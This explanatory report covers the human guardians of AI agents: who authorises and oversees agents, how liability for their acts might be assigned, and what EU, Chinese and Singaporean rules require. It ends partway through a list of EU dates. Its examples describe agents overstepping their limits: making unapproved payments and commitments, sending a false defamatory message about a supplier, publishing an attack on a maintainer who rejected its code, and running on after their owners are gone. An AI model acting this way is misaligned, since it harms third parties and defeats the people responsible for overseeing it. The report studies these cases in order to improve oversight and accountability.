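# Human guardians of AI agents: who answers for an agent, what they must be told, and how many agents they can oversee

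## What is a human guardian of an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools. Its guardian is the human who authorises it, is responsible for overseeing it and answers for what it does. "Guardian" is a working term, since software companies, regulators and researchers variously write of owners, sponsors, principals and supervisors, and do not always mean the same job. The role matters because agents now send messages, spend money and change computer systems, often with nobody checking each step.

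### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A language model needs a human to act on its output, while an agent can act by itself, even on false information, according to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a paper on the worries of people who govern AI inside companies. A person who reads a chatbot's answer and acts on it catches some of the mistakes, and is the obvious person to ask when something goes wrong. An agent works without such a reader.

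*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a human. Suppose an employee asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and files the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly cap, Claude may ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy to find out what the cap is, even though nobody wrote that step in advance.

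According to Anthropic, what an agent can do depends on the model, the instructions and guardrails around the model, the tools the agent can use, and the environment it runs in. Different people usually control these. For example, the company that trained the model did not choose which bank account to connect. An agent can also start other agents, called sub-agents, and instruct them to work on parts of the task in parallel. Anthropic acknowledges that users then no longer see a single thread of actions.

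In a hypothetical case, the manager of a small clinic sets up an agent to look after supplies. It reads the stock list, orders gloves, syringes and vaccines when they run low, pays the invoices from the clinic's account and writes to suppliers about late or wrong deliveries. It sometimes starts a sub-agent to compare prices. One week the agent pays an invoice twice and sends a supplier a message that cancels a standing order, though no one at the clinic made the payments or wrote the message.

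Responsibility for an agent's mistake can be hard to assign because several parties could have prevented it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper from the GPT-4 era by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company running the product could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept the agent from making purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Each can blame the others. The paper concludes that at least one "human entity", which can be a corporation, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. Under that rule someone would have to pay, but not necessarily anyone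 who knew what the agent was doing.

### Three jobs that may fall to different people

Authorising an agent means allowing it to run and deciding its purpose, access and budget. Overseeing it means finding out what it does and stepping in when necessary. Answering for it means explaining its conduct to the people it affected and accepting the consequences. The clinic manager does all three alone, but larger organisations tend to divide them among several people.

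Microsoft divides responsibility for an agent among several roles in Entra Agent ID, its system for giving agents identities on a company's network. An agent can have "owners", who configure it and manage its credentials, and "sponsors", who are accountable for its purpose and decide whether the company still needs it. It can also have a "manager" in the company hierarchy. Creating an agent identity requires a sponsor, but owners and managers are optional. A sponsor can disable the agent but cannot change its settings, and a manager can do neither. The sponsor's listed duties cover renewals, access requests and security incidents, but not day-to-day monitoring.

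So a person can be named as responsible for an agent without being informed about it, and even an informed person may be unable to stop it. An organisation chart with a name beside every agent shows only that someone has been named as responsible. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), on agents in small and medium-sized companies, describes a case close to the clinic's, in which an agent may prepare an invoice check but the finance department owns the booking and the payment. The paper also warns against using employees as "liability buffers" for badly designed systems, people who are "formally responsible but practically powerless". *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) applies a stricter test. It looks for a "responsibility anchor", a traceable person or organisational role with formal authority to accept or reject the risk that remains. A "product owner" qualifies only if the role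 carries that authority.

It is less settled whether the guardian has to be an individual. Microsoft lets a group act as sponsor and gives every member a sponsor's rights. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a law firm's summary of Singapore's January 2026 framework, describes tying each agent to a "supervising agent", meaning a human user or a department that authorises the agent's actions. A department can hold a budget and receive a complaint, but it takes a particular person to notice that a payment looks odd, so this report treats the guardian as a human being, even where a company pays the damages.

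### Guardian, provider, deployer and third party

The provider is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the system to use. In the example, a software company is the provider, the clinic is the deployer and the manager is the guardian. The suppliers and patients are affected third parties, who had no say in whether the agent was used. Someone who runs an agent at home to book holidays is both deployer and guardian.

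Sources use different terms for these roles. Shavit and colleagues use "system deployer" for the party that builds and operates a product on top of a model, which is closer to what this report calls a provider. Their "user" is whoever starts the agent and gives it a goal.

The guardian, deployer and provider also have different duties. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) assign the guardian, whom they call the "principal", the duty to set the terms on which the agent acts and to check the results. The deployer must appoint a competent overseer, and the provider must supply a system that a person can oversee. A provider's failure does not release the manager from her own duties. Baum and colleagues also separate answerability from blame, so the manager must explain to the supplier why the order was cancelled even if she did nothing wrong.

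### How far the comparison with legal guardianship goes

In law, a guardian looks after the affairs of someone who cannot manage them alone, typically a child. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in a similar sense and contrasts guardianship with ownership. An owner has rights over a thing, usually including the right to transfer, alter or destroy it, while a guardian has a fiduciary duty to act for the ward's benefit. The paper's examples of wards are human children and the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which has been a legal person since 2017. It also compares the guardian to a company's board of directors. An AI system with this kind of guardian would have limited legal personhood.

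Unlike a child's guardian, who owes duties mainly to the child, the clinic manager owes hers mainly to the clinic whose money the agent spends, the suppliers it writes to, and the patients who need the vaccines to arrive. She may delete the agent if it misbehaves, and sometimes she should. In the vocabulary of Leibo and colleagues, she is closer to an owner.

The borrowed word "guardian" is still useful because it describes a job, whereas ownership is chiefly a list of powers, and a person can own something without paying it any attention. A guardian also gives outsiders somebody to turn to. Leibo and colleagues value this too, since an identified guardian can be a stable party for the law to sanction, but they doubt that it is enough. A guardian may argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent's decision, and an agent may outlast its guardian and become an "orphan", which is part of their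 case for giving some agents a limited legal personhood of their own.

Business writing uses the word "guardian" differently. Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* defines "guardian agents" as AI designed to monitor other AI. This software is offered as a way to reduce what humans must review, and it is not a guardian in the sense used here.

### Three positions a human can take

A guardian can **approve each action** before the agent takes it, which researchers call having a human in the loop. For example, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the coding agent Claude Code asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Permissions can also vary by action, so an agent may read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation. In Anthropic's "Plan Mode", the user reviews, edits and accepts a whole plan before the agent acts, instead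 of approving each action separately.

One held action can delay everything behind it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that the software work out which planned steps depend on the held one and carry on with the rest. If the clinic's vaccine order is waiting for the manager, the glove invoice can still go ahead. Once she answers, the software should recheck the dependent steps against current information before running them.

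**Watching and intervening.** The agent runs without asking for approval, and the human, now "on the loop", watches its work and intervenes when something looks wrong. Programmers seem to move towards this role as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an Anthropic study, new users of Claude Code give it full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share passes 40 percent. Interruptions also rise, from about 5 percent of work steps to about 9 percent. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, which is plausible, but people who stay with a tool for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. The figures also come from coding, where a user can often undo a bad change more easily than the clinic can recover a payment.

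**Setting limits beforehand and inspecting afterwards.** Baum and colleagues call the setting of limits "anticipatory" oversight, and they argue for it on the grounds that some harm isn't visible in any single action. In their example, an agent handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a good reason: the slot was taken, or the topic was peripheral. Most of the declined requests came from students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares about supervising students and would have objected to the pattern, but she couldn't have seen it from an approval prompt for any one refusal.

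Their remedy is a written "normative agenda" with four kinds of content: the purposes of the delegation, the boundaries of what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the triggers for returning a decision to a human. For the clinic, that might mean keeping two weeks' stock, buying only from listed suppliers, preferring reliability to price for vaccines, and asking the manager whenever a supplier's bank details change. The manager later reads the logs to see how the agent interpreted her instructions, then revises them. This is a philosophical proposal, not a tested procedure. Baum and colleagues leave open whether current systems can meet its technical conditions, and hold that high-risk deployments should wait until systems can.

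Checking a payment after it has gone through does little to undo it, so *AI Agents Under EU Law* calls for real-time intervention in irreversible actions: confirmation before high-impact steps, an undo function where feasible, and limits that the deployer can adjust. One guardian can oversee the same agent in different ways for different tasks. The manager might approve every new supplier herself, monitor large payments as they go through, and let the agent order gloves within a spending limit, checking the log once a month.

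### Sheridan's five functions of a supervisor

A version of this job existed long before language models. In the 1980s Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied "supervisory control", in which a person directs a computer that runs an aircraft, a power plant or a robot. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the term to the way a boss gives staff general directions and gets summaries back. It divides the supervisor's work into a cycle of five functions.

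| Function | What the supervisor does | What the clinic manager does |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decides what the machine should do and when it should stop | Decides what the agent may order and how much it may spend |
| Teach | Programs those decisions into the machine | Writes the instructions and sets the payment limit |
| Monitor | Watches normal operation and makes small adjustments | Looks over the day's orders and raises a stock level |
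| Intervene | Breaks in to stop a task, start another or take over by hand | Halts a payment and telephones the supplier |
| Learn | Draws on experience to plan better | Finds a double payment in the log and changes the rule |

"Teach" is Sheridan's own word; the joint report uses "instruct". *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) lists six functions, because it counts discovering that the machine has failed or finished as a separate function. The separate entry is useful because a supervisor cannot intervene in a failure that nobody has noticed.

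Sheridan and Hennessy accepted that a supervisor cannot be aware of every event in a complex system at once. They wanted the machine to supply only the information a decision needs, in the clearest form, and to alert the supervisor to conditions that require attention. They also observed that how much an operator checks a system depends on how trustworthy it seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. Likewise, the fact that some Claude Code users stop approving each step does not by itself show that their trust is well founded, though it may be.

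Baum and colleagues apply the five functions to AI agents. Planning and teaching come before a run, monitoring and intervening during it, and learning after it. Monitoring is the most impaired, because attention fades over time and close watching cancels the benefit of delegating, so the guardian has to do more of the work before and after the run. The comparison with staff is also weaker here. A manager can ask an employee whether they see why something matters, and can rely on years of training and shared habits. An agent has no such professional background, and a conversation with it may not change how it behaves next time. The clinic manager could just tell a new assistant to be careful with the vaccine supplier, but she has to write down what "careful" means for the agent.

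## Who answers in law for what an agent does?

Suppose the clinic's agent is chasing a late delivery of vaccines. It writes to three neighbouring clinics that the supplier has been shipping expired stock, which is false. Two of the clinics cancel their contracts, and the supplier wants compensation. The manager neither wrote nor approved the message, and learns of it from the supplier's lawyer. A false statement that damages someone's reputation is defamation. If a clerk had sent this one, the case would be fairly routine. When an agent sends it, there are at least five ways to decide who pays. Most come from American law, and some are only proposals.

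### The defence that the agent acted alone

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from asserting that the system did so autonomously. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025), the rule took effect on 1 January 2026.

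The ban leaves defendants their other defences. They can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was more at fault. The lawyers Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that the Act also does not create strict liability, meaning liability without fault. A clinic manager in California could not argue that the agent acted alone, but she could argue that nobody would expect software for ordering gloves to invent a story about expired vaccines, which is close to the same defence. How much AB 316 changes will depend on how judges treat the foreseeability argument.

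In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after their grandmother died in November 2022. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's web page said they could not apply after travelling, and the airline refused a refund. On 14 February 2024, the tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

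Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots, but did not explain why. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. This was a small-claims decision about software that only gave information, against a company that barely argued the point, and no American court has to follow it. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires the claimant to have reasonably relied on the false statement. The clinic's supplier could not make that claim, because the other clinics relied on the message and the supplier did not.

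If an agent cannot be held legally responsible, a person or a company must be. The models differ on who that should be and on what the supplier must prove first.

| Model | Who pays | What the supplier must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Principal and agent | The clinic | The message was defamatory and fell within the work the clinic gave the agent |
| Negligence | Whoever was careless: the clinic, the software company or both | A duty of care, a breach of it, a causal link and a loss |
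| Product liability | The software company | A defect in the agent's design, manufacture or warnings caused the loss |
| Keeper of an animal | The clinic, as the agent's owner | The clinic kept the agent and, on the older rule for dogs, knew it was dangerous |
| Sorting by interaction | The clinic, the software company or both | At which step the agent left its task, and who should have prevented that |

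### Principal and agent

In law, a principal is someone on whose behalf an agent acts. An employer, for example, is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their jobs, even if the employer was careful. This rule is hard to apply to software because many wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two solutions. Courts can presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they can disregard intention and judge the program's conduct by an objective standard, such as reasonable care.

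Ayres and Balkin argue that the mental tests exist to protect people's liberty. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, because a harsher rule would frighten people out of saying valuable things. Software has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. They also argue that, in general, people should not get a lighter duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. If the clinic would have had to pay for a clerk's false message, it should also have to pay for an AI agent's.

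Their discussion of defamation doesn't quite fit the clinic. It covers a person who prompts a language model, reads the answer and decides whether to publish it, and so has a duty to take reasonable steps to check it. The clinic manager never had that decision to make, so the supplier would have to rely on the broader principle that people answer for what agents do on their behalf.

The next question is the scope of the agent's job. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, an openly speculative essay by a non-lawyer, would define that scope by the user agreement, the developer's standing instructions to the model and the user's own prompts. The user would answer for the agent unless it "wildly violates" that scope. In one of the essay's examples, a user asks for a flight, and the agent kidnaps an airline boss's son and demands tickets as ransom. Writing to other clinics to chase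 a delivery is strange but much less extreme, so the clinic would probably have to pay.

Contract law already covers much of this. Most American states have statutes on electronic transactions, which the law blog profhoffman (2026) summarises as "whatever the agent did, in legal effect, the deployer did". Ayres and Balkin cite Connecticut's, which lets electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew of it. These statutes would apply to the agent's orders and payments, but not to a defamatory message.

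Agency law also assumes that it is clear whom the agent works for. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that AI agents have other principals in the background, and that current agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with them. A software company whose built-in instructions steer the clinic's agent seems to be one such principal. Lee would adapt agency law to account for these principals rather than abandon it.

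### Negligence

Under negligence, the clinic pays only if it was careless. A plaintiff in California must prove a duty of care, a breach, that the breach was both the actual and the proximate cause of the injury, and damage, according to a California Legislature analysis of AB 316. For AI, this means developers or users are liable if their oversight or deployment falls below a reasonable standard. The supplier would therefore look for what the manager did wrong beforehand. Perhaps she let the agent write to anyone, or had seen it exaggerate in an earlier message and done nothing. She would answer with records of the limits she set. Lee, Ryan and colleagues list access controls, approval gates, test results and logs as evidence that can distinguish a supervised deployment from an unmanaged one.

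Most of the scholarly argument is about foreseeability. Nobody can predict which false statement a language model will produce, and Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, warns that "proximate cause" may become a label that courts attach afterwards. One reply, which Yao takes from the legal scholar Anat Lior, is that such failures are foreseeable as a class even when the particular failure is not. That seems right for the clinic, since anyone who gives a language model an email account can expect it to write something false eventually. But, as Yao objects, this shows only that somebody owed a duty, not how to split the fault between the manager and the software company.

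Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is less worried about causation. Courts already have ways to decide medical malpractice cases when it is uncertain whether better treatment would have helped the patient, and Herbosch would extend those methods to AI.

The standard of reasonable care will also change as models improve. Ayres and Balkin wrote in 2024 that users could not yet reasonably rely on a model's output without checking it, but that they might be able to once false statements became rare. A supplier will then have a weaker case against a manager who didn't check the output, even if the supplier loses just as much.

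In *Moffatt*, the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but it did not discuss how the airline had built or tested its chatbot. It relied on the fact that the chatbot contradicted the website and that the airline could not explain why customers should have checked one against the other. If courts take that approach to agents, negligence will be easier to prove than the scholarly debate suggests.

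### Product liability

Ayres and Balkin compare a model that makes defamatory statements to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because a model does not work as a journalist does, by investigating before publishing. Its designers should take reasonable care over training data, filter harmful output, test for risks and keep updating the system. They should also warn users, but a warning does not excuse a poor design. If one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells the service, each would owe duties that match its role.

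Holding the supplier liable has the advantage that a software company probably has more money than a clinic. The disadvantage is that a defect may be difficult to prove. Henderson (2026) concedes in *Rethinking Robot Liability* that this looks hard in a network of billions or trillions of inscrutable numbers, but thinks product law will cope better than critics expect. The legal categories of defect also need revising, because software does not fit them neatly. A manufacturing defect is normally a flaw in one item, while a design defect is a flaw in the plan. Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

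Some early support comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a wrongful-death case over a 14-year-old's use of a chatbot. A federal court in Florida let several claims go forward on allegations about the product's design and foreseeable harm but, according to Lee, Ryan and colleagues, did not decide the merits. The supplier's loss also differs in kind from the harm in that case. Herbosch observes that writing on the subject concentrates on driverless cars and medical AI, and therefore on physical harm, although these are a small fraction of AI's uses.

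### The keeper of an animal

Jordi Weinstock of Harvard Law School compares AI agents to dogs because both can cause harm, aren't human and usually have owners. He explains his "Canine Agentic Framework" in *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, a July 2026 interview in the Harvard Gazette. The framework rates agents on dangerousness and "domesticity". Domesticity covers how closely an agent is tied to a responsible party and how far anyone can control it. Air Canada's chatbot is a Pomeranian, with a clear owner and little capacity for harm. A military system is a pitbull, dangerous but owned. An agent without an owner is a fox if the danger is minor and a wolf if it is serious, as when an agent empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet.

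Weinstock treats access to money as making an agent much more dangerous. The clinic's agent pays invoices, so it is closer to the pitbull than its routine job suggests, and the supplier sues the clinic as the agent's owner.

What the supplier must then prove depends on which animal rule a court borrows, and Weinstock doesn't choose one. At common law, the keeper of a wild animal is liable for the harm it does, even if the keeper wasn't at fault. Someone hurt by a dog traditionally had to show that the keeper knew it was dangerous, though many American states have since dropped that requirement for bites. Under the older dog rule, the clinic might owe nothing for the agent's first false message but a good deal for the second. The framework is more useful for sorting agents by risk, and for identifying those without owners, than for settling a particular lawsuit.

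### Sorting cases by how human and agent interacted

Yao proposes that courts examine the particular step that did the harm, and how human and agent were working together at that point. The main evidence is the log, a timestamped record of instructions, messages, tool calls and approvals. Four questions sort the step:

- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful act, as means to an end?
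- Did the act fall within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
- Did it cross a high-risk boundary, for instance by being irreversible or affecting outsiders, without anybody's confirmation?

If the human controlled every step, the system was only a tool and ordinary product law applies. If the human set the goal and the agent chose the means, Yao borrows the rule for independent contractors, under which a client who specifies a result but not the method is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. Sebastian Heyneman, for example, asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao would place responsibility on the companies that let an agent make such a promise with no spending cap or request for confirmation.

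If the agent instead replaced the human's goal with another, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", who has left the job altogether to do something else. The user is then no longer liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a design that allowed the agent to change the goal.

For the clinic, the result depends on why the agent sent the message. If the log shows that the agent contacted the other clinics to press the supplier into delivering, the message was a means to the manager's goal, even if a bad one, and the contractor rule applies. If the agent was instead trying to discredit the supplier for rejecting its complaint, the case would resemble a February 2026 incident in which a coding agent reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had turned down its work. Yao treats that incident in stages: the operator authorised the agent to fix bugs and blog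 about them, the agent drifted when it wrote the attack, and a human should have had to confirm publication.

On either version, the software company could bear much of the loss. The manager's share would grow if she had knowingly switched on a setting that lets the agent send messages without being asked. Even then, Yao holds that permission to reply autonomously does not cover fabricating allegations about a third party, and that the design remains defective unless it had specific warnings, narrow permissions or a fresh check before that point.

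Under the contractor rule, a manager who writes careful instructions is more likely to be liable than one who types a single line and leaves the agent unsupervised, because careful instructions control how the work is done. Yao reduces this problem by making an operator's liability depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. But the agent replaced a clerk who was an employee, and the clinic would have been liable for the clerk's mistakes. The rule therefore lets the clinic reduce its liability by replacing a person with software, which Ayres and Balkin reject. The supplier could also sue a human contractor, who may well have insurance, but it cannot sue the agent.

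The likely defendants also tend to control the logs. Yao would let courts hold missing or doctored records against whoever was in charge of them, but has not yet tested the scheme against how courts decide such cases.

### Should somebody pay without fault?

Under strict liability the supplier would have to show only that the agent caused its loss. The argument for strict liability is strongest for people who had no say in whether AI was used. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a patient who doesn't know that the hospital is using AI. The supplier is in the patient's position because it could not have set a spending limit or read the log, and it would struggle to prove what went wrong inside somebody else's system. According to Yao, the legal scholar David Vladeck argues that advanced AI undermines the assumptions of agency law so thoroughly that strict liability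 may be the only stable rule.

Henderson opposes strict liability for all AI harms because the risks vary too much for one rule. An AI-enabled treadmill, for example, doesn't pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot. Negligence and product liability have a long record of adapting to new technology. Henderson would leave potential catastrophes to specific legislation and many of the remaining losses to insurance. Henderson also sees no theory of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that could justify treating harms by AI differently from the same harms by people. Herbosch likewise prefers targeted changes, mainly for very complex systems and for those whose benefits go largely to others. A clinic that must pay for all the harm a useful agent causes but gets only part of its benefit may use it too little.

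The two sides disagree less than they seem to, at least about the clinic. An employer already pays for an employee's wrong without being at fault. If courts judge the agent's message by an objective standard, as Ayres and Balkin want, a false claim about expired vaccines very likely fails it, and the clinic pays under either rule. The rules give different results when the agent did everything a careful person would have done and harm followed anyway. Henderson's objection is persuasive here, because the clinic would pay if an agent caused the harm but not if an equally careful clerk did.

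The liability of AI companies is less settled. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three legal changes to make these companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds fundamental gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

Missouri came close to making guardians liable by statute. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would have made any harm from an AI system the responsibility of "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", whether they used the system as intended or misused it. This reads like strict liability, but the bill also provided that an owner's failure to supervise "may constitute negligence", which would add little if owners were already liable for all harm. Developers would have been liable for defects,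 and courts could also have held parent companies liable if they deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages.

A House committee merged the bill with a similar one and approved the result by 10 votes to 0. The merged text, *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*, replaced "owner" with "deployer" and tied proper oversight to risk-management standards from a federal agency. In negligence cases, those who followed the standards would have escaped punitive damages. The official summary no longer mentions parent companies. Under either version, the clinic would have been the main target. The bill died when the legislature adjourned, according to *Missouri* (2026), ungovr's tracker of AI law. *Adjourned* (2026), a newsletter on the legislature, gives the date as 15 May 2026.

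### When no guardian is left

All these models work only if there is someone to sue. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner's death, and then causes harm. They find a precedent in maritime law. A ship can do immense damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it if nobody comes forward to satisfy the claim. A court might likewise seize an ownerless agent's funds or "arrest" its software. The agent would need only the parts of legal personhood that make this possible, which they call "sanctionability without suffrage". Weinstock also raises the idea that an agent might one day sue and be sued, though he prefers the term "incorporation" because "personhood" makes people uneasy.

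The strength of the argument depends on how the guardian was lost. When a guardian dies, an executor normally takes over the estate and its debts, which would include the agent's accounts and hosting contracts. If the clinic manager dies, the clinic can appoint someone else. Leibo and colleagues describe the difficult case, in which years have passed and no heir knew that the agent existed.

A guardian in hiding can still be liable, but the supplier does not know who the guardian is. Giving the agent legal status would not identify the guardian, and it could make hiding more attractive, since a guardian might leave an agent with no money to take the blame. Weinstock's example of a fox, which he describes as having no owner, is an agent that spread false rumours about the maintainer who had rejected its code. This appears to be the incident that Yao analyses. Yao cites the maintainer's own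 account, whose title includes the words "The Operator Came Forward", so that agent had an owner all along, though outsiders did not know who it was.

Guardians can also disappear for good, as when a shell company dissolves. Weinstock expects a worse problem, in which thousands of layers of agents instruct one another until nobody can connect an act to any principal, but he gives no example of such a system. He also describes "strays", agents that somebody set running and forgot. A stray's guardian remains liable in principle, but it may be impossible to find them.

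In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan replies that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. She argues that for two thousand years non-human legal persons have worked through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". Her examples run from the Roman *universitas*, a kind of corporate body, to companies, Hindu idols and rivers. This weakens Leibo and colleagues' use of the Whanganui River as an example, because the river has people to act for it. An orphaned agent does not, and granting it personhood would not provide them.

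Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, separate an entity's legal status from the attribution of its conduct to somebody. Courts have long inferred intent from behaviour and imputed it to companies, which have no minds. They can do the same with an agent's conduct and hold a developer, deployer or user responsible, without making the agent a person. Gervais and Nay call personhood "a blunt instrument". Mukherjee (2026), in *Operational Agency*, also aims to trace human culpability without making AI a legal person. Attribution works well for the clinic, where there are several candidates to hold responsible. It is less help with a true orphan, because there must be somebody to attribute the conduct to.

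One weakness of the comparison with ships is that a ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, while deleting an agent raises no money and copies of it may be running elsewhere. Arresting an agent would compensate the victim only if the agent holds funds that a court can reach. If it does, a legislature could let courts seize those funds as abandoned property without calling the agent a person. Leibo and colleagues might regard even that as a limited form of personhood, so part of the disagreement is about what "personhood" means.

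Several American states have already passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a survey of such bills, counts twelve states where legislators have introduced them and four that have passed them: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (June 2026) still listed Tennessee's bill as pending. In Oklahoma, where the House passed its bill 94 to 2, a sponsor told reporters that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*.

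Both *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* and The Regulatory Review call laws that ban AI personhood premature. The survey adds that a ban does not make a company's accountability clearer, because courts can already hold several parties responsible, and that it may discourage later lawmakers from working out who should pay. The survey leaves open whether agents should have personhood, which might give them an incentive to behave safely but might also let them accumulate resources legally. A later legislature can repeal these bans, so The Regulatory Review overstates its case when it complains that they close the question permanently.

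If the orphaned agent has no money, the supplier goes unpaid under either side's theory. Yao accepts that where the liable party cannot pay, strict liability, compulsory insurance or a no-fault compensation fund works better than dividing blame more finely. Insurers have begun to sell such cover, and HSB announced an AI liability policy for small businesses in March 2026. A clinic could buy one voluntarily, but nobody will renew the policy of a forgotten agent, so for orphaned agents the money would probably have to come from a fund.

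## What do current rules require of the responsible human?

Suppose the clinic's manager gives the agent that buys gloves and syringes a second job, filling a nurse's post. It reads the applications, ranks the candidates, books interviews and writes the rejections. In the European Union, this would change the manager's legal position. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, classes recruitment as a "high-risk" use and has detailed rules on how people must oversee high-risk systems. Buying gloves is not a high-risk use, so those rules do not cover it.

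Elsewhere, governments have mostly issued policy papers, voluntary guidance and drafts. The table shows the provisions that matter most to a guardian.

| Instrument | Who is bound | What the human must be able to do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Law, but not applicable until December 2027 or August 2028 |
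| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Oversee the system with enough competence, training, authority and support | Law, with the same dates |
| China's Implementation Opinions on agents | Nobody directly; they set tasks for ministries and industry | Know what the agent does and have the final decision | Policy document of 8 May 2026 |
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Nobody; it advises organisations that deploy agents | Approve the agent's actions at set checkpoints | Voluntary guidance of January 2026 |

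### Article 14: a system that people can oversee

Article 14 binds the provider. A company that sells a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it behaves oddly;
- stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily;
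- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

For the nurse's post, the manager might need to know that the agent marks candidates down for gaps in their employment. She would also need a way to bring back a rejected candidate and a way to stop the agent before it sends the other letters. The provider must build some of these measures into the software. It can leave others to the clinic, such as a rule that a second person reads every rejection, but it must identify them before it sells the system.

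The oversight must also match the system's risk and autonomy. A company that sells a more autonomous agent must therefore provide for more oversight, which is a problem if customers buy the agent mainly to avoid supervising it.

### Article 26: a person with authority

Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system, in this case the clinic, to assign oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The overseer therefore can't be a department, although several people from the same department can share the work.

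Authority is the most demanding of these conditions. If the manager tells the receptionist to watch the agent but doesn't let him pause it, the clinic has named an overseer and perhaps informed him, but it has not complied. *The Integrator Advantage* calls someone in this position a "liability buffer".

The clinic must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell candidates that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or people's rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Separate reporting rules apply to serious incidents.

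All of these duties fall on the clinic as an organisation. The Act gives the receptionist a role but no legal duty, so a regulator that found the oversight inadequate would pursue the clinic. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so someone whose agent books the family holiday has no duties under Article 26, however much money the agent can spend.

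### When the EU rules start

Neither article applies yet. The rules for recruitment and similar uses were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier, on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Another firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services;
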